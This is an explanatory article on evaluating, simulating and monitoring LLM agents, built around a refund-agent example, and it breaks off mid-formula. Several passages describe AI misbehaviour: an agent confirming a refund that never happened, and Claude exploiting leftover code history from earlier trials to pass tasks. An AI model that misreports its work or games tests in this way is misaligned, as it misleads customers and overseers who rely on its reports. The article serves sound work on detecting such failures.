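# Testing, simulating and monitoring LLM agents in production, and whether evals are unit tests

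## LLM agents and the tools that check them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a passage of text and produces words likely to come next. An LLM agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, calling other software and responding to the results. Companies use agents to write code, research questions and answer customers. Since agents can also move money, delete files and send messages, the companies that build them test them before release and monitor them afterwards. Developers call these tests evals, short for evaluations. An eval gives an AI system a task and scores the result.

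Developers disagree about what evals are. Some treat them as unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for ordinary code. Others treat them as statistical measurements. A third group sees them as a supplement to real use and human judgement.

### The agent loop

The word "agent" had no agreed meaning for years. Willison (2025), who had long been reluctant to use it, adopted a definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function the model can request, such as a database lookup. The model itself only produces text. The agent harness is the software around the model that supplies the instructions, runs the tools and manages the model's input. Willison's *How coding agents work* describes a coding agent as a harness that extends a model with hidden prompts and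 callable tools.

A customer-support agent for an online shop will serve as a running example. It may refund up to $100 and must pass larger refunds to a person. A customer writes that a $40 mug arrived broken. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the refund policy, a list of the available tools and the customer's message. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. The model then outputs a request to refund $40, which the harness passes to the payment system. The harness adds the payment system's response to the text and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a message to the customer with no tool request, so the loop stops.

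OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle in Codex, the company's coding agent. A turn runs from the user's message to the agent's reply and can contain many rounds of model calls and tool calls. When the user writes again, the harness includes the earlier conversation in the new prompt, so the prompt keeps growing and the harness has to manage its length. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned some of its methods for this from bugs that users ran into.

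Errors carry from one step to the next because each model call starts from the text produced by earlier steps. Suppose the customer has two orders, the $40 mug and a $140 kettle, and complains about the kettle, but the model looks up the mug. Every later step is reasonable for the mug order. The amount is within the limit, the payment goes through, and the customer gets a polite confirmation. But the shop has refunded the wrong item, and the model has handled a complaint that should have gone to a person.

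Multi-agent systems have the same weakness at the planning stage. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agent systems fail, points out that a missing subtask or a badly assigned tool can damage later work before any agent has acted. It also describes harnesses that drop the oldest text when a conversation gets too long, which can remove an early instruction that still matters.

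If each step in an agent's run had a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, a 20-step run would be right throughout only about 67% of the time (0.98^20). This is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent. An agent may recover after an error message, or one wrong order number may make every later step wrong.

### Tasks, trials, traces and outcomes

An agent's closing message is unreliable evidence of what the agent did. OpenAI notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it changed, although each turn still ends with a message to the user. For the refund agent, the output that matters is an entry in the shop's refund table. The model writes the message and the payment system creates the entry, but nothing ensures that they match. For example, the payment system might time out without creating an entry. The harness adds the error to the text,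 but the model could still write "I've refunded your $40". The customer would then have confirmation of a refund that isn't in the database.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, makes the same point with a flight-booking agent that reports a booking when no reservation may exist. Its vocabulary has become a convenient standard:

- A *task* is one test case with defined inputs and criteria for success. For example: a customer asks for $140 back on the kettle, and the agent succeeds if it issues no refund and the request ends up in a person's queue.
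- A *trial* is one attempt at a task. Model output varies between runs, so developers usually run several trials of each.
- The *trace* is the complete record of a run, including messages, tool calls and results.
- The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends, which here means the contents of the refund table and the queue.
- A *grader* scores the trial. It can be code that queries the database, a person who reads the conversation, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that marks the run against written criteria.

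A grader that reads only the closing message would pass the run with the missing refund, while one that queries the database would fail it. But the database check would pass an agent that refunded the right amount without first verifying who was asking, and only the trace shows that omission, so one task often has several graders. In a sample refund task from Anthropic, code checks that the refund went through, the agent verified the customer's identity, the amount stayed within $100 and the conversation took no more than ten turns. An LLM judge scores whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

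All of this can happen with or without real customers. Offline evaluation scores the agent on prepared tasks, while online evaluation scores its runs with real users, during or after the run. The developer wrote down the right result for the kettle task in advance, but nobody has done so for a live conversation. Code can still compare the agent's message with the refund table, but a person may have to judge whether the customer deserved a refund.

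In both settings the score measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic stresses. A team that rewrites the refund policy in the prompt has a new agent to test, even if the model is the same.

### How programmers test ordinary software

Programmers had settled habits of testing long before language models, and much of the argument about evals concerns how far those habits carry over. A unit test checks one small piece of code by itself. The shop's software might include a function, `route_refund`, that takes an amount and returns where the request should go. A unit test for it needs three lines:

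```python
def test_large_refund_goes_to_a_person():
    destination = route_refund(amount=140)
    assert destination == "person"
```

The first line names the test, the second calls the function with a $140 refund, and the third fails the test unless the function returns "person". The test runs in milliseconds and needs no language model. For a simple function, it gives the same result every time until somebody changes the code. A careful programmer would add another test at exactly $100, since mistakes with limits tend to occur at the boundary.

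An integration test checks that separate parts work together. It might run the refund code for $40 and then look for the new entry in a test copy of the database. An end-to-end test uses the whole system from outside, as a customer would. For example, a script might open the chat page, type a complaint and then check the customer's balance. A regression test can be any of these sizes, and its purpose is to show when a change breaks something that used to work. Programmers often write one just after fixing a bug, to catch the bug if it comes back.

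An agent contains a lot of ordinary code, and these tests apply to that code unchanged. If the refund tool rejects any amount above $100, a unit test can confirm that the limit holds whatever the model outputs. The agent could still issue two $70 refunds for the same kettle unless the code checks their total. A unit test of the tool cannot establish whether the model will pick the right order or report a failed payment honestly, so those behaviors need an eval.

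Evals and unit tests also overlap, since an eval's grader can consist of unit tests, and this confuses newcomers. For example, SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks built from real bug reports in Python projects, gives a coding agent a bug to fix and then runs the project's tests on the result.

### Three kinds of tool

An evaluation tool takes in a set of tasks, the graders and a way to start the agent. It runs the tasks, records every step and applies the graders. It then returns a score for each trial and totals for the whole set, often with cost and speed, so that a developer can compare two versions of the agent. The tool also needs to reset the environment between trials. If one trial leaves a refund in the database, the next can pass the database check without the agent doing anything. Anthropic found a similar problem in its own evals, where Claude gained an unfair advantage on some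 tasks by examining the history of code changes left over from previous trials.

Simulation tools imitate the user and the environment that an agent interacts with. A fixed script works poorly for testing a support agent, because the customer's second message depends on the agent's first. The developer instead writes a description of a customer, for instance an impatient one who wants $140 back and will propose two payments of $70 if refused. A simulated user, a language model told to play that customer, then talks to the agent. The tool also provides stand-ins for the order database and the payment system. Each simulation produces a finished conversation and a final state of the environment, which a grader can then assess.

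During an agent's live runs, the harness sends an observability tool a timed entry, or span, for each model call and tool call. The tool turns these into searchable traces, charts of cost and delay, alerts and, if the team has set up online evaluation, scores. Companies already had monitoring tools for ordinary software, but Whiting (2026), in *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance Tools Of 2026 (So Far)*, observes that these were designed to warn of problems like a failing server or an overloaded network. The refund for the wrong order would not trigger those warnings, because every server answered promptly and every request succeeded. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that searching system logs for abnormal patterns is inadequate for failures specific to agents.

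Many products do more than one of these jobs. Promptfoo is mainly an evaluation tool. It is an open-source program and code library for testing LLM applications and red-teaming them (attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses). OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it was acquiring Promptfoo and would keep building the open-source project, but the deal had not yet closed. Braintrust combines offline evaluation with observability, and its `autoevals` library includes ready-made graders for qualities like factuality.

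τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench pair an agent with a simulated customer in settings such as retail support and airline booking. Harbor runs agents in containers (sealed-off software environments) and can run many trials at once across cloud providers. WebArena gives agents tasks in a web browser. When a task involves placing an order, WebArena's graders check both the page the agent reached and whether the order exists in the site's backend.

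Observability tools have changed ownership the most. Langfuse is an open-source platform for tracing and evaluation that teams can run on their own servers. In January, the database company ClickHouse (2026) announced its purchase of Langfuse. In *Langfuse joins ClickHouse*, Deichmann, Klingen and Rawert (2026) promised users that Langfuse would stay committed to open source. LangSmith offers similar functions and is closely tied to LangChain, a framework for building LLM applications. Cisco has completed its purchase of Galileo, according to Splunk, and Galileo's product is now called Splunk Agent Observability.

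Arize AI makes two products, a managed service called AX and a free tool called Phoenix. Arize calls Phoenix open source (*Arize AX or Arize Phoenix*, 2026), while Whiting calls it "source-available", meaning that anyone may read the code but the licence restricts some uses. Dynatrace (2026), an established monitoring company, announced in August that it would acquire Arize.

Datadog, another company that started in ordinary monitoring, has moved towards evaluation. Its agent product now lets teams compare versions of an agent on production traffic, according to InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026).

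### From a live failure to a test case

Engineers use the three kinds of tool together when something goes wrong with a real customer. Suppose the customer with the broken mug complains that the refund never arrived. An engineer finds the conversation in the observability tool and reads the trace, which shows that the refund request was sent, the payment system timed out, and the model then output a message confirming the refund.

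The engineer then rebuilds the situation as a task. They add a customer with a $40 order to the test database, enter the original complaint with personal details removed, and set the stand-in payment system to time out on every call. To succeed, the agent must pass the case to a person and must not tell the customer that the money is on its way. Requiring a refund would be unfair, because no refund can go through. Anthropic recommends preparing a known good solution that passes every grader, which proves that the task is solvable. It considers a task clear if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a run.

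It makes sense to run the new task on the unchanged agent first. If the agent passes every trial, either the task doesn't reproduce the cause or the failure is rare enough to need many more trials. Once the agent fails the task, the engineer can make a fix, perhaps a new line in the prompt or an automatic retry in the harness, and run the trials again. The engineer should also add a companion task in which the payment succeeds, since an agent adjusted only to avoid false confirmations might stop confirming real refunds. Anthropic similarly warns that a team that tests only whether its agent searches the web when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything.

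Once the agent passes both tasks reliably, the team adds them to its regression eval, the set of tasks the agent already handles, and reruns that set whenever it changes the prompt, the harness or the model. Anthropic says 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are enough to start with.

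## The case for treating evals as unit tests

A team that reruns its old failures after every change is doing what programmers have long done with regression tests, so some developers conclude that evals are nothing new. In *What Are Evals?*, Pocock writes, "Evals are the AI developer's unit tests." *Introducing AI Evals*, from Google's Chrome for Developers, also defines evals as tests for AI features and tells web developers that their existing testing skills carry over. Sentry, which makes error-monitoring software, puts the case most bluntly in the title of *Evals are just tests, so why aren’t engineers writing them?*

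Sentry argues that evals follow the same procedure as unit tests, though nobody in this camp thinks a language model behaves like an ordinary function. In a unit test, a programmer sets up some data, runs the code, compares the result with an expectation and gets a pass or a fail. An eval follows the same steps, sometimes with an extra layer such as an LLM judge between the output and the final check. Chrome for Developers' *Conclusion* adds that web developers already test pages on browsers and devices they cannot control, where one input can lead to several behaviors. However, a given browser usually handles the same page the same way each time, while a model may respond differently to the same input.

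The idea of treating evals as unit tests is older than most agents. Lundberg co-wrote a post called *Testing Language Models (and Prompts) Like We Test Software*, with the summary "You should" under its title.

### Husain's three levels

*Your AI Product Needs Evals* (Husain, 2024) applies the comparison to Lucy, an AI assistant from Rechat, a company that makes software for estate agents. Husain worked on Lucy as a consultant. Rewriting the prompt brought quick progress at first, but then Lucy stopped improving. Each fix caused a new failure elsewhere, the prompts grew long and unwieldy, and the team had little beyond its own impressions to judge how well Lucy worked.

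Husain's remedy has three levels, ordered by cost. Unit tests are the cheapest, and Husain often runs them on every code change. At the second level, people and LLM judges review recorded conversations on a regular schedule. A/B tests, which compare versions on real users, are the most expensive, and Husain saves them for significant product changes. He suggests getting a good share of the unit tests to pass before using LLM judges.

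To write the unit tests, the team split Lucy's job into features and each feature into scenarios. One feature finds property listings. For example, a user asks for homes in San Jose with more than three bedrooms for less than $2 million, and the model turns the request into a database query. The team wrote requests that should match one listing, several or none. Each has an assertion, a line of code that fails the test if a condition is false. For a request with one match, the assertion is `len(listing_array) == 1`.

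This check doesn't depend on how Lucy words the reply. It is also loose, because a query that found one wrong house would pass, and Husain calls the example oversimplified. A stricter test would specify the expected house. The test database would also have to stay frozen, because a new listing in San Jose could turn one match into two.

Other assertions apply to every feature. Rechat's database labels each record with a UUID, a long identifier that customers should never see. Lucy's prompt includes an instruction to leave UUIDs out. A test strips any text inside double curly braces from the message, searches the rest for the 36-character pattern of a UUID, and fails if it finds one.

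Husain often has a language model write the test inputs. For Lucy's contacts feature, the prompt asked for 50 instructions to create a contact, each paired with a second instruction to look that contact up. The test runs both and expects the lookup to return exactly one result, so nobody has to write the right answers by hand. But a failure doesn't show whether the creation or the lookup went wrong. Someone should also read the generated inputs. The sample pair in Husain's own prompt creates a contact called "John" and then asks for the email address of "John Smith", whom a working assistant might not find.

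Rechat ended up with hundreds of these tests and kept updating them as users found new ways to break Lucy. Vercel follows a similar rule for v0, its tool for generating web interfaces: "anything you can express as an assertion, express as an assertion". Its checks run in milliseconds. They confirm that the generated code parses and that every imported library exists, and one measures the ratio of comments to code as a sign of a lazy model.

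### A test suite for the refund agent

The same approach works for the shop's refund agent. The suite below assumes a helper function, `run_agent`, which the team would write once. It resets a test copy of the shop's database, gives the agent a customer's message, waits for the agent to finish and returns a record of what happened.

```python
ORDERS = {"mug": 40, "kettle": 140}

def test_small_refund():
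    run = run_agent("My mug arrived broken.", ORDERS)
    assert run.refunds == [("mug", 40)]
    assert "verify_identity" in run.tools_used

def test_large_refund_goes_to_a_person():
    run = run_agent("My kettle arrived broken.", ORDERS)
    assert run.refunds == []
    assert run.passed_to_person == ["kettle"]

def test_split_refund():
    run = run_agent("Refund my kettle in two payments of $70.", ORDERS)
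    assert run.refunds == []

def test_payment_timeout():
    run = run_agent("My mug arrived broken.", ORDERS, payments="time out")
    assert run.passed_to_person == ["mug"]
    assert "refunded" not in run.last_message
```

The kettle test and the earlier test of `route_refund` are both called unit tests, but the earlier one called a single function, while the kettle test runs the model, the harness and the tools together. A strict programmer would call the kettle test an end-to-end test. People who call evals unit tests mostly mean that the checks are small, automatic and frequent.

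Most of these assertions test the outcome. The identity check tests the trace, and it only requires that the agent used the tool at some point. Anthropic warns against tests that demand an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's author didn't foresee. Here, though, a test could fairly require the agent to verify the customer before paying them, since verifying them afterwards is useless.

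The last line of the suite is its weakest, because it would fail a true message such as "I haven't refunded you yet" and pass a false one such as "Your money is on its way." An LLM judge could tell them apart more reliably, but it would cost more and make errors of its own.

Teams usually run such a suite through continuous integration (CI), a service that runs a project's tests whenever a programmer proposes a change. Suppose too many customers are waiting to talk to a person, so a developer adds a line to the agent's prompt: "Resolve the problem yourself whenever you can." The CI service first runs the ordinary unit tests, which all pass within a second because no function has changed. Then it runs the four agent tests with a live model. Three pass, but `test_split_refund` fails. The report shows two $70 refunds where there should be none, and the service blocks the change.

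The developer could reword the new line, but a better repair is to make the refund tool look up the item's price and reject every payment for an item that costs more than $100. Adding up the payments wouldn't be enough, because the tool would still pay out the first $70. An ordinary unit test can cover the new check. The developer makes the repair, the suite runs again, and the change goes through.

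Sentry's main complaint is that many teams keep their evals out of this process. If the results sit on a separate platform, an engineer can merge a harmful change without seeing them, and a product manager or a customer finds the problem later. David Cramer, a Sentry engineer, built `vitest-evals` so that developers can write an eval in the same form as their other tests. Sentry also proposed exporting eval scores in JUnit XML, a format that most build tools already accept.

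Cost mostly determines how many evals to run and when. Chrome for Developers' *Run evaluations* recommends running 10 to 30 handwritten inputs with coded checks on every merge, and about 30 more with an LLM judge. It recommends saving a set of about 1,000 inputs for major releases. Chrome's team calls the coded checks fast and cheap because no LLM does the grading. But the application still has to call its model to produce the output being graded, and an agent may call the model ten times in one run.

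Developers who adjust a prompt every day until the same fixed set of tests passes may also end up with a prompt that suits those tests and little else. Chrome's documentation therefore adds a final test for each release, using 1,000 inputs drawn at random from a pool that the developers haven't tuned against.

### What a team gets from the tests

The most obvious benefit of treating evals as unit tests is that they record past failures. Prompts fill up with lines whose purpose nobody remembers. If someone shortens the refund agent's prompt and deletes the sentence about payment timeouts, `test_payment_timeout` should fail, and the developer learns why the sentence was there. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a frozen set of important cases and earlier failures, and running it automatically whenever the model, prompt templates, search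 ranking or underlying documents change. The checks fail if a constraint is broken, for example by a new factual error or a weaker refusal, but not if the wording changes harmlessly.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that turns a recorded incident into such a test. The tool stores every model output and tool result from the failed run. In one of the paper's six incidents, an agent took the size of a refund from the order's identification number. The test for that incident passes the recorded refund request to the current refund tool and checks that a cap blocks it. For all six incidents, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code and on harmless edits.

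Chawla and Koul then made 192 small deliberate changes to the repaired tools, and the tests flagged 51 of them. None of the other 141 let the recorded unsafe action through. Most had no effect on the one input that each incident supplied, so a test built from one incident protects against little beyond that incident. Chawla and Koul also wrote the incidents, repairs and checks together and used a simulated model. Their results are good evidence that the mechanism works on the code around a model, but don't show how a real model would behave.

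Writing tests also makes a team decide what success means. Anthropic points out that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about unusual cases. They might disagree, for example, about whether a $95 vase with $8 postage exceeds the shop's $100 limit. A test for this case has to assert one answer, so somebody has to settle the question. Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, built its evals around three requirements: don't break things, do what the user asked, and do it well. Anthropic encourages product managers and salespeople to write tasks too, because they often know best what customers expect.

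Small tests also help engineers find the cause of a failure. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026), Kohl, Kruse and colleagues at BMW and Amazon Web Services argue that most agent tests treat the whole system as a sealed box, so engineers learn little about why a test failed. They recommend the test pyramid from ordinary software, with many tests of small parts, fewer tests of parts working together, and only a few of the entire system.

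Agents are hard to unit test because the model takes part in nearly everything they do. Kohl and colleagues replace the model with a mock, which returns an output the programmer wrote in advance. Suppose the mock always outputs a request to refund $40 for the mug. If the refund table stays empty, the fault is in the harness or the tool, because no model took part. If that test passes but the same case fails with a live model, the engineer should look at the prompt or the model's choices. Kohl and colleagues report faster diagnosis in their case studies, though the figures they cite for money saved come from ordinary software. A mocked test also doesn't show what a real model would request.

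Many teams skip the harder tests. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* and found that developers concentrate on checking basic functions and restricting risky actions. Few tests cover limits, hostile inputs or failures that involve several tool calls. `test_split_refund` involves all three. Dai and colleagues could see only what the developers had published, so companies with private test suites may do better.

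The last benefit is faster upgrades to new models. According to Anthropic, a team without evals faces weeks of testing when a stronger model comes out, while a team with them can upgrade in days. Anthropic sells models and gives no figures for this, but the claim is plausible because the team can rerun its suite with the new model and read the list of failures. In Pocock's account, developers without evals learn from their users that a provider has changed the model behind their application.

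### A prompt change that helped one task and hurt another

The case for testing every change depends on Pocock's argument that capitalizing one word in a prompt can alter any output, so "in AI systems, no change is small". By contrast, changing the capitals in an app's menu affects only the menu.

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested a milder version of this claim by checking whether prompt additions that sound like general improvements help on every task. The original comparison, from January, used one model, Llama 3 8B, and 50 handwritten cases. With the improved prompt, the number of cases the model passed rose from 8 to 10 out of 15 on following instructions, but fell from 20 to 18 out of 20 on extracting data and from 14 to 12 out of 15 on answering questions from supplied documents. Each result changed by only two cases, which could easily be chance.

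A revised version of the study is more informative. Commey expanded each of the three test sets to 30 cases with variants generated from templates, added a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and compared five prompts. The baseline was a plain task prompt. Another prompt added a short wrapper telling the model to follow instructions, which changed almost nothing. The other three added, respectively, generic rules after the user's request, a full "improved" system prompt, and general guidance that explicitly preserved the task's own requirements. Code did all the grading, and a case passed only if every check passed.

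| Cases passed, out of 30 | Baseline | Generic rules | Full improved prompt | Guidance preserving task rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, data extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, questions from documents | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instruction following | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, data extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, questions from documents | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
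| Qwen 2.5, instruction following | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

With the generic rules, Qwen's score rose from 4 to 22 on extraction but fell from 26 to 9 on answering questions from documents. A developer who tested only extraction would have seen a large improvement and shipped a serious regression. Llama's drop from 19 to 16 is much weaker evidence, since a difference of three cases in 30 could easily be chance.

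The extraction results also reversed between the two versions of the study, with the improved prompt looking slightly harmful in January and essential in the revision. The baseline may have scored zero in the revision because the new grader accepts an extraction only if the entire reply is valid JSON, a standard data format. If so, the scores depended as much on the definition of a pass as on the prompt.

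Commey's findings support testing a prompt edit on every task the product handles, including those the edit wasn't meant to affect. They don't show how often such edits backfire in an agent built on a current model, because both models tested are small and old by the standards of 2026, each case ran once, and the tasks involved single replies with no tools. One person also designed the prompts, the tasks and the checks.

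### Regression evals and capability evals

Programmers expect their regression tests to pass, but a team also needs tasks that its agent can't yet do. Anthropic separates regression evals from capability evals. The pass rate of a regression eval should stay close to 100%, so any drop suggests that something has broken. A capability eval should start with a low pass rate so that the team can see progress.

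Suppose the shop wants its agent to refund orders paid for partly with a gift card, which means returning each part of the money to the right place. At first the agent succeeds in 3 trials out of 10. These tasks belong in the capability eval, which measures whether the agent can do them at all, because a failure there is no reason to block a release. After a better tool description and a new model, the agent passes almost every time, so the team moves the tasks to the regression eval. Anthropic calls this graduating. The tasks now measure whether the agent still handles these refunds reliably, and a failure counts as a fault.

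After enough tasks graduate from the capability eval, it runs out of hard ones. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was unimpressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 because its own evals consisted of short coding problems, which didn't capture the model's gains on longer work. Qodo then wrote a harder eval that showed those gains much more clearly.

Anthropic would keep tasks that always pass and run them continuously as a regression eval. Husain and Shankar argue instead in *AI Evals*, a long set of answers from their course for engineers, that an eval with a perfect score gives no new information, so a team should first try to make it harder and otherwise consider retiring it or running it less often. How often they would run it depends on its cost and on how serious a failure would be. A code assertion that checks whether a contact was saved costs almost nothing, so they would keep running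 it on every change. An expensive LLM judge that passes everything might run every two weeks, but they would run it before each release if the failure would be serious, such as a legal assistant disclosing confidential information.

People disagree more sharply about writing evals before the feature exists. In ordinary software this is called test-driven development. A programmer writes a failing test, changes the code until it passes and then tidies the code. Anthropic recommends the equivalent for agents and says it often builds features as bets on what models will be able to do in a few months. When a new model arrives, running the capability eval shows which bets were right.

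Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, answer "Generally no". They argue that a language model can fail in endless ways, so a team that guesses in advance how it will fail will write evals for problems that never happen. They would rather teams read real conversations first and write evals for the errors they find. They make an exception for constraints known from the start, such as never mentioning a competitor.

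The refund agent needs both approaches. The $100 limit is company policy, so developers can write a test for it before they build the agent. Few people would think to test for a false confirmation after a payment timeout until they had seen one. Even in ordinary software, the evidence for writing tests first is mixed. Kohl and colleagues cite some studies that found it improved code and others that found it slowed programmers down.

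### Pass rates below 100%

A programmer normally fixes every failing unit test before a release. Many developers who call evals unit tests don't hold agents to that standard. The sample eval in Sentry's post passes with a score of 0.6. When Sentry built a code review tool, it replaced several confusing metrics with a single pass or fail for each item, and reported that the tool succeeded on 40.32% of the items. Husain and Shankar even treat a perfect score as a warning that the evals are too easy, and suggest that a 70% pass rate may be more meaningful.

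Chrome's documentation is stricter, requiring a 100% pass rate on the small sets that run before every merge and requiring developers to stop and fix any failure. For the set of 1,000 inputs, it allows a weighted score, in which a toxic output reduces a case's score to zero while a dull color scheme only lowers it.

Much of this disagreement goes away once a team sorts its tests by how serious a failure would be. Husain wrote in 2024 that "you don't necessarily need a 100% pass rate" and called the rate a product decision that depends on which failures a team will tolerate. The shop can tolerate an occasional curt reply, so it might accept 90% on tone and still block any release in which the agent refunds the kettle. If the next run scores 86% on tone, the shop then has to decide what to do without knowing whether the agent got worse.

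## The case for treating evals as statistical measurement

If the shop scored 50 trials for tone, a fall from 90% to 86% means that 43 passed instead of 45. Rerunning the unchanged agent could easily produce a difference of two. Developers who see evals as statistical measurements therefore treat every score as an estimate with a margin of error, and think the comparison with unit tests hides that margin.

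### An app that counts letters

*Evals Are Not Unit Tests* (Pesok, 2025) illustrates the problem with a story about an app that counts letters in the names of fruits. The developer asks how many Rs are in "strawberry", gets the right answer twice in a row and launches the app. Then a user called John asks the same question, and the app answers two. The developer spends a night writing a longer prompt, gets ten correct answers in a row and launches again. John then lists eight fruits and asks for the total number of Rs. The app answers five, but the correct total is eight.

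John's first complaint shows that the developer ran too few trials. An app that is right 75% of the time will answer correctly twice in a row 56% of the time (0.75²). Even ten correct answers in a row are weak evidence, since an app that is right 90% of the time will do that about 35% of the time. John's second complaint arose because the developer tested only one question when users would ask many others, so repeating the strawberry question more times wouldn't have helped.

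Pesok pictures the possible inputs as a basketball court, where each question is a shot and harder questions are farther from the basket. The developer marks each spot blue for a hit or red for a miss. Counting the Rs in four fruit names after replacing every vowel with an R is a very long shot, but it is still on the court. Counting the syllables in "carrot" is out of bounds, because nobody would use this app for that. A good set of tasks covers the whole court. Pesok recommends reading about 100 random conversations a week, along with user ratings and complaints, to learn what users ask.

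In practice, this advice overlaps a lot with Husain's. Pesok, who works on v0 at Vercel, favors simple pass-or-fail checks written in code and recommends running them in CI. The disagreement is about how to read the results. A failed unit test holds up the release, while a red patch on the court shows the team where to work next. Pesok doesn't say how many shots are needed to be sure of a patch's color. An audience member asked about running the same question five times, but the recording ends partway through the answer.

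### Why the same agent gets different scores

A language model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, but runs can still differ because computers round the results of arithmetic. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore change the last digits of the result, and the order can depend on which other requests a server is handling at the time. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small change can determine which one is picked.

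In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much agents' scores vary between repeated runs. They tested three models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, running every task ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 runs. With the model, harness and temperature unchanged, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores were no steadier at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's output was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

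Lowering the temperature can also change the agent the team is trying to measure. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview, one of the three models, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to eval statistics from Anthropic, advises against changing the temperature just to get steadier scores.

The models in this experiment are weak by the standards of late 2026, and an agent that solves nearly every task has less room to vary. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that teams measure the spread for their own agent instead of using these figures. But newer models vary too. In *AgentLens* (2026), an agent built on GLM-5.1 attempted the same 32 scenarios five times. It passed 15 every time, failed 1 every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. The researchers picked a mid-range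 model to expose this variation, so half is probably higher than typical.

Many evals also give partial credit, so a result can get better or worse without switching between pass and fail. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on its first attempt at an expense task and 0.10 on its third. A team that saw only the first attempt would rate the agent much higher than a team that saw only the third.

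Evals also differ from unit tests in how their inputs are chosen. A few tests with refund amounts around $100 cover `route_refund` fairly well, but no short list of tests can cover everything that customers might write. Miller treats an eval's tasks as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible tasks, and the score as an estimate of how well the agent would do on that population.

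The assumption that eval tasks are a random sample often fails. If a team builds its tasks from past failures, a 90% score doesn't mean that 90% of customers will get good service, and a margin of error can't correct for the way the team chose the tasks. To estimate the rate for customers, the team would have to draw its tasks at random from real conversations.

### pass@k and pass^k

Suppose that an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its trials at some task, and that the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't affect another. One trial fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* trials fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

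pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The probability that all *k* trials succeed is:

pass^k = p^k

With *p* = 0.75 and *k* = 3, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. The same agent can therefore look nearly perfect or rather poor, depending on the metric. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, which Anthropic recommends for agents that customers expect to work every time. It recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough. A programmer can ask a coding agent for three patches and keep the one that passes the tests, but the shop can't choose among three replies after sending them to a customer.

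Most evals contain many tasks, and it's tempting to put the average success rate into these formulas. That gives the wrong answer if some tasks are harder than others. All three agents below succeed in 75% of trials on average:

| Success rate on each task | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% on every task | 98% | 42% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 50% on the other half | 94% | 56% |
| 100% on three quarters of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 75% | 75% |

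The last agent always gets the same result on a given task, so repeating a trial changes nothing. The correct method is to calculate pass@k or pass^k for each task and then average the results. Applying the formulas to the average success rate instead can give very different figures. In the other harness that Bjarnason and colleagues tried, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average, which would predict a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. The real figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

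A team also never knows *p* exactly. If the agent passes 8 of 10 trials, cubing 0.8 gives a pass^3 of 51%, but this method gives slightly too high an estimate on average. The standard estimate is the fraction of all possible groups of three trials in which all three passed. Ten trials can form 120 groups of three, and the eight successes can form 56, so the estimate is 56/120, or 47%.

### The margin of error

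The standard error of a pass rate measures how far it typically lands from the true rate. For *n* independent trials it is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 90% on 50 trials, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 4.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 points, each way. The shop's 90% for tone is therefore compatible with a true rate from 82% to 98%, and the later score of 86% is well inside that range.

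This formula assumes that the pass rate roughly follows a bell curve, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred tasks. It fails most obviously when the agent passes all 50 trials, because it then gives a standard error of zero, as if the agent could never fail. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, runs from about 93% to 100%.

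Comparing two versions takes far more data than most people expect, because both scores have errors. Suppose the old version's true rate is 90% and the new one's is 87%. The shop wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of trials needed for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

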